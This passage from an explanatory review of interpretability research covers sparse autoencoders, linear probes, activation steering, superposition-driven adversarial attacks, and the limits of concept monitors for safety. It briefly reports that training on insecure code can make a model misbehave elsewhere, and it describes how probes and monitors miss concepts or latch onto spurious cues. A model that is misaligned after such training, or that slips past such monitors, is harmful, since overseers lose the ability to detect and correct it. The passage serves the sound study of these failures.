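The claims get roughly more ambitious down the table, but one doesn't imply another. In tests on artificial data that Shi and colleagues review, Bal found latents that stayed at zero whenever a concept was present, even though their dictionary entries matched that concept's known direction. Replacement can also succeed without explaining much. Anthropic's circuit-tracing method replaces parts of a model with learned latents and adds error terms for whatever the latents miss. Because of these terms, the result always matches the original model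 on the prompt under study, no matter how much of the computation is in the error terms.

Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions in a set correctly, but only 48.1 percent after researchers at Anthropic added harmful intent to the questions. Suppressing a single latent associated with refusal restored accuracy to 93 percent. The model therefore uses something along that latent's direction on these questions, although the researchers didn't test broadly for other effects.

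Predicting what a latent does is harder, and in another preliminary test from Anthropic, knowing what activates it helped little. A language model had to pick, from three to five latents with similar descriptions, the one that would steer a given prompt. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.457 when given only the texts that most activated each latent. The score improved to 0.355 when the model was also given the later latents that each latent affects and the output words that each promotes.

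### What a failed probe shows

If a linear probe does no better than guessing, the layer may not encode the concept, or may encode it in a way that only a nonlinear decoder can read, as in the earlier example of two concepts in one dimension. Training a nonlinear probe can test for the second possibility, although a sufficiently flexible probe might itself compute the concept from other information in the layer.

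The concept may also be too rare in the training data. If it occurs in one text in 10,000, a random sample of 1,024 texts has a 90 percent chance of containing no examples. Researchers can write or generate examples, but these may differ from natural ones in ways that the probe then learns.

A probe may also fail because it is in the wrong place. Shi and colleagues describe a spelling task in which information about a word's first letter has moved to the final token of the prompt by layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B. In later layers, a probe at the word could fail even though the model still has the information. The researcher's definition of the concept may also differ from how the model represents it, as with the black and white stones in Othello.

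A failed probe is better evidence that a layer doesn't encode a concept if nonlinear probes also fail, there are plenty of examples, and the same procedure finds a similar concept that the layer is known to encode. Even then, the conclusion applies only to the layer and tokens tested.

### What a successful probe leaves open

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that predicts the labels, but that information may come from a different concept. Suppose a layer doesn't encode concept i but does encode concept j, which is present in 90 percent of the texts with i and 10 percent of those without it. A probe that reads only j will then be 90 percent accurate on balanced data. On new texts where i and j are unrelated, its accuracy will fall to 50 percent.

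Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found such a case in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. One SAE latent distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and chance is 0.5. But the latent responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. A linear probe trained on the same data was also most active on punctuation.

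Researchers can expose this problem by changing the test data so that the suspected cue no longer predicts the label. But this only rules out cues they have thought of, and a probe that passes may still read a concept that the model doesn't use.

### Sparse autoencoders and probes on named concepts

If an SAE's latents match a model's concepts, a detector built from a few latents might need less training data and be less likely to learn accidental cues. Several teams have tested this since 2025, mostly with disappointing results.

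*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma models. The supervised methods had 144 training texts per concept, half of which contained it. The test texts included difficult negatives that used a related word in another sense. The paper also tested steering, which means changing activations so that the model's answer includes a concept. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one poor rating lowers it sharply.

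| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen using the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts, without activations | 0.914 | – |
| SAE latent chosen by its published description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

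Using labelled texts to choose the latent raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, which means that poor descriptions caused much of the original shortfall. The detection scores are also weak evidence of what the activations encode, because counting words in the text worked almost as well as the best methods.

Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 more varied tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or basketball players' names, and mostly tested Gemma-2-9B. They tested whether adding SAE probes to five standard kinds of probe improved results when they chose the best method for each task on validation data. They chose SAE probes for 14 tasks, but average performance on the test data fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also didn't help on average when the training set was small, with as few as two examples, or when one class was rare. When some of the labels were wrong, a standard linear probe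 did better than an SAE probe in a direct comparison.

SAE probes also often did worse on eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations the AUC fell to 0.64, because the latent didn't respond to the French phrase. Removing latents that seemed irrelevant improved the AUC by only 0.024 on this task, so accidental cues were not the main problem.

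The comparison depended on the baseline. SAE probes beat standard probes on 2.2 percent of datasets when both used only the last token. The share rose to 19.6 percent when only the SAE probes could use every token, and fell to 8.7 percent when the standard probes could too.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to a Gemma model, then tested them on different datasets that also disguised the requests in new ways. Linear probes were nearly perfect even on the new data. A probe using a single sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent could not fit the training data. Probes using about 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse on the new data. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed about half of the gap with the linear probes.

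Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions were also significantly worse on the new data than probes trained on the original activations. The SAE had therefore lost relevant information, so limiting the probe to a few latents was not the only problem. The team gave SAE research a lower priority, citing this result and similar ones from other groups.

### Replies in defence of sparse autoencoders

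In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) reply that these tests all start from a concept someone has already named. An SAE computes its latents from h, so they can't contain information about the concept that h lacks, and a probe trained for the concept has a natural advantage. *Position* argues that SAEs are more useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for, such as what makes people click on a headline. Kantamneni and colleagues found the punctuation cue this way, but later showed that an ordinary probe could reveal it too.

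Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the DeepMind experiment didn't test how well an SAE decomposes activations, because even with a perfect SAE, a probe limited to a few latents might not generalise better than an ordinary one. The objection is fair if the experiment is used to draw conclusions about all SAEs from one probing task. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but that such a large one suggested the SAE had not found the right concepts, or that harmful intent is not a single concept in the model.

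Marks sees more promise in cases where no labelled data separate a wanted concept from an unwanted one. Marks and colleagues tested this on a classifier meant to recognise professions but trained on data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person read descriptions of the latents that influenced the classifier and switched off those unrelated to profession. In Pythia-70M, this raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 24.4 to 76.0 percent, while switching off the same number of random latents had no effect. Marks later acknowledged that deleting gendered words also works well, so the task is easier than it first appeared.

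None of these results counts against superposition itself. They concern how well current dictionaries recover concepts.

### How steering one concept shifts others

The simplest kind of steering adds a multiple of concept i's direction to the activations:

h′ = h + αaᵢ

If bⱼ is the reading direction for another concept j, its reading changes to

bⱼ·h′ = bⱼ·h + α(bⱼ·aᵢ)

Adding α times one concept's direction to an activation shifts the reading of another concept j by α times the overlap between j's direction and the added one. When the number of concepts m exceeds the dimension d, this overlap can't be zero for every pair of concepts.

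Suppose a layer has a million random concept directions in 4,096 dimensions, an active concept has value 1, and a concept counts as present if its projection exceeds 0.5. If there is no other interference, adding one concept's direction at strength 5 would almost certainly not push any absent concept over the threshold. At strength 10, about 690 absent concepts would cross it, and at strength 20, about 55,000 would. Side effects can therefore appear suddenly as steering gets stronger. Related concepts may overlap more than random ones and so cross the threshold at lower strengths.

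The choice of vector matters as well. In the earlier example, a_cat = (1, 0), a_happy = (0.6, 0.8), and the probe b = (1, −0.75) reads "cat" perfectly. In terms of the two concept directions,

b = 1.56a_cat − 0.94a_happy

Adding the probe's weights to h would therefore make the text more about cats but also much less happy, whereas adding a_cat would change only the cat concept. The difference between average activations is a better estimate of a_cat, because it equals a multiple of a_cat plus the directions of any concepts that tend to accompany cats. This may be why the difference steered better than the probe in Wu and colleagues' tests, although the two were equally good at detection.

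### Measured side effects

Wu and colleagues found that, with every method they tested, stronger steering made models worse at following instructions. In the earlier layers, the concept also became less evident once the steering was too strong. They didn't measure which other concepts changed.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, obtained much better results by using labelled posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, to choose SAE latents. For several topics, steering scored nearly as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but it remained below prompting. Prompting scores also rose with the new labels, so some of the improvement probably came from easier concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen still describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model.

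Shi and colleagues review clearer measurements of the damage interventions cause in image generators. Cassano and colleagues tested published methods that remove a concept by multiplying its SAE latents by a negative number. A model used as a judge detected visible defects in 43 to 61 percent of the resulting images, compared with 1 to 2 percent without the intervention. For one method, using the latents only to locate the concept and then replacing those parts of the activations reduced the defect rate from 57 to 16 percent. Finding the concept was therefore easier than changing it without causing defects. In models of brain recordings, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues could not suppress information about a patient's age without affecting information about disease, or the reverse.

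Interference could produce such effects, but so could other mechanisms. Cassano and colleagues found that between 45 and 100 percent of the altered activations had lengths outside the normal range, which could disrupt a model even if all its concept directions were perpendicular. Age and disease are also related in patients, which may lead a model to represent them together. To isolate interference, researchers would have to measure the shift in each concept's reading and compare it with the shift the formula predicts.

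Fine-tuning may have similar side effects. Minegishi and colleagues argue that training which strengthens one concept also strengthens those that overlap with it. They say this could explain why training on insecure computer code can make a model misbehave elsewhere. From a mixed set of secure and insecure code, they removed the half of the examples closest to directions associated with toxic text. The number of misaligned answers from Gemma-2-2B fell from 87 to 57, a larger drop than after removing as many examples at random. Filtering the examples with a language model worked about as well, so the result doesn't show that overlap was the cause.

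### Interference and adversarial inputs

An adversarial input has small, deliberate changes that make a network give a wrong answer even though the right answer has not changed. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested whether superposition can make networks vulnerable to such inputs.

Their toy networks received several pieces of evidence for each of m classes and had to identify the class with the most. A middle layer compressed the evidence into d dimensions, with three classes per dimension in the main tests. The changes that made the networks misclassify closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between class directions, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. But in networks this simple, the weights determine the most effective change whether or not the directions overlap, so the match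 alone doesn't show that overlap caused the errors.

The controls are better evidence. With as many dimensions as classes, the networks learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the right answer. Adding classes while keeping d fixed made the networks steadily easier to attack. Forcing one class direction to stay perpendicular to the others kept attacks involving the other classes from affecting that class's inputs.

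Overlap also explained when an attack on one toy network would work on another. Only 5 percent of attacks transferred when the classes were independent, because separately trained networks arranged them differently. The rate rose to 98 percent when correlations between classes led the networks to the same arrangement.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. For each successful attack, they used the overlaps to predict its effects on the classes not involved, then compared the predictions with the actual effects. The correlation was 0.89 with ten classes in two dimensions and 0.16 with ten classes in ten dimensions. Some attacks still succeeded in ten dimensions, so other weaknesses must also matter. The two-dimensional classifier was also less accurate on ordinary images, at 59 percent compared with 89 percent for the ten-dimensional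 one.

This pattern also appeared without a narrow layer. In classifiers with 384 dimensions, stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions that held 95 percent of the variance from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. A layer can therefore effectively use fewer dimensions than it has, which matters for any estimate of the gap between concept count and dimension.

The toy experiments show that superposition can be enough to cause adversarial errors, and Stevinson and colleagues claim no more than that. In the image classifiers, the attacks followed the overlaps when the overlaps were large, but nobody showed that reducing overlap at a fixed width and accuracy makes a classifier more robust. The experiments also concerned class directions at the output, so they don't settle what happens to concepts inside a language model.

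*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) makes the related theoretical argument that compressed sensing guarantees recovery only under random conditions, not adversarial ones. This is too broad, because some compressed sensing guarantees cover every k-sparse input. However, an attacker can activate more than k concepts, and those guarantees then no longer apply.

### Monitoring one concept and ruling out others

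For a known concept, a linear probe is often a good monitor. It needs labelled examples and one weight vector but no dictionary, and in the DeepMind test it worked on requests quite unlike its training data. Users still need to test it on examples where likely cues are missing and on inputs designed to fool it.

Showing that nothing else of concern is present is a much larger task, because it requires a list of all the concepts that matter and a reliable detector for each. If a layer has a million concepts and each detector gives a false alarm on one input in 1,000, an average input will set off about 1,000 false alarms. With 20 concepts active, false alarms would outnumber correct detections by about 50 to 1. To average less than one false alarm per input, each detector would need a false-alarm rate below one in a million.

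Better detectors would not help with concepts missing from the list, and even very large dictionaries have gaps. The largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, lacks features for some London boroughs.

Some researchers had hoped that SAEs would lead to "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on a complete and accurate account of what a model computes. Marks accepts that SAEs have fallen short of this, but doubts that a complete account would be much more useful than a rough one. That may be true for investigating a particular failure, where one relevant latent can be enough. But a rough account is not enough to certify that a concept is absent, because an incomplete dictionary can miss the concept without any sign of the omission.
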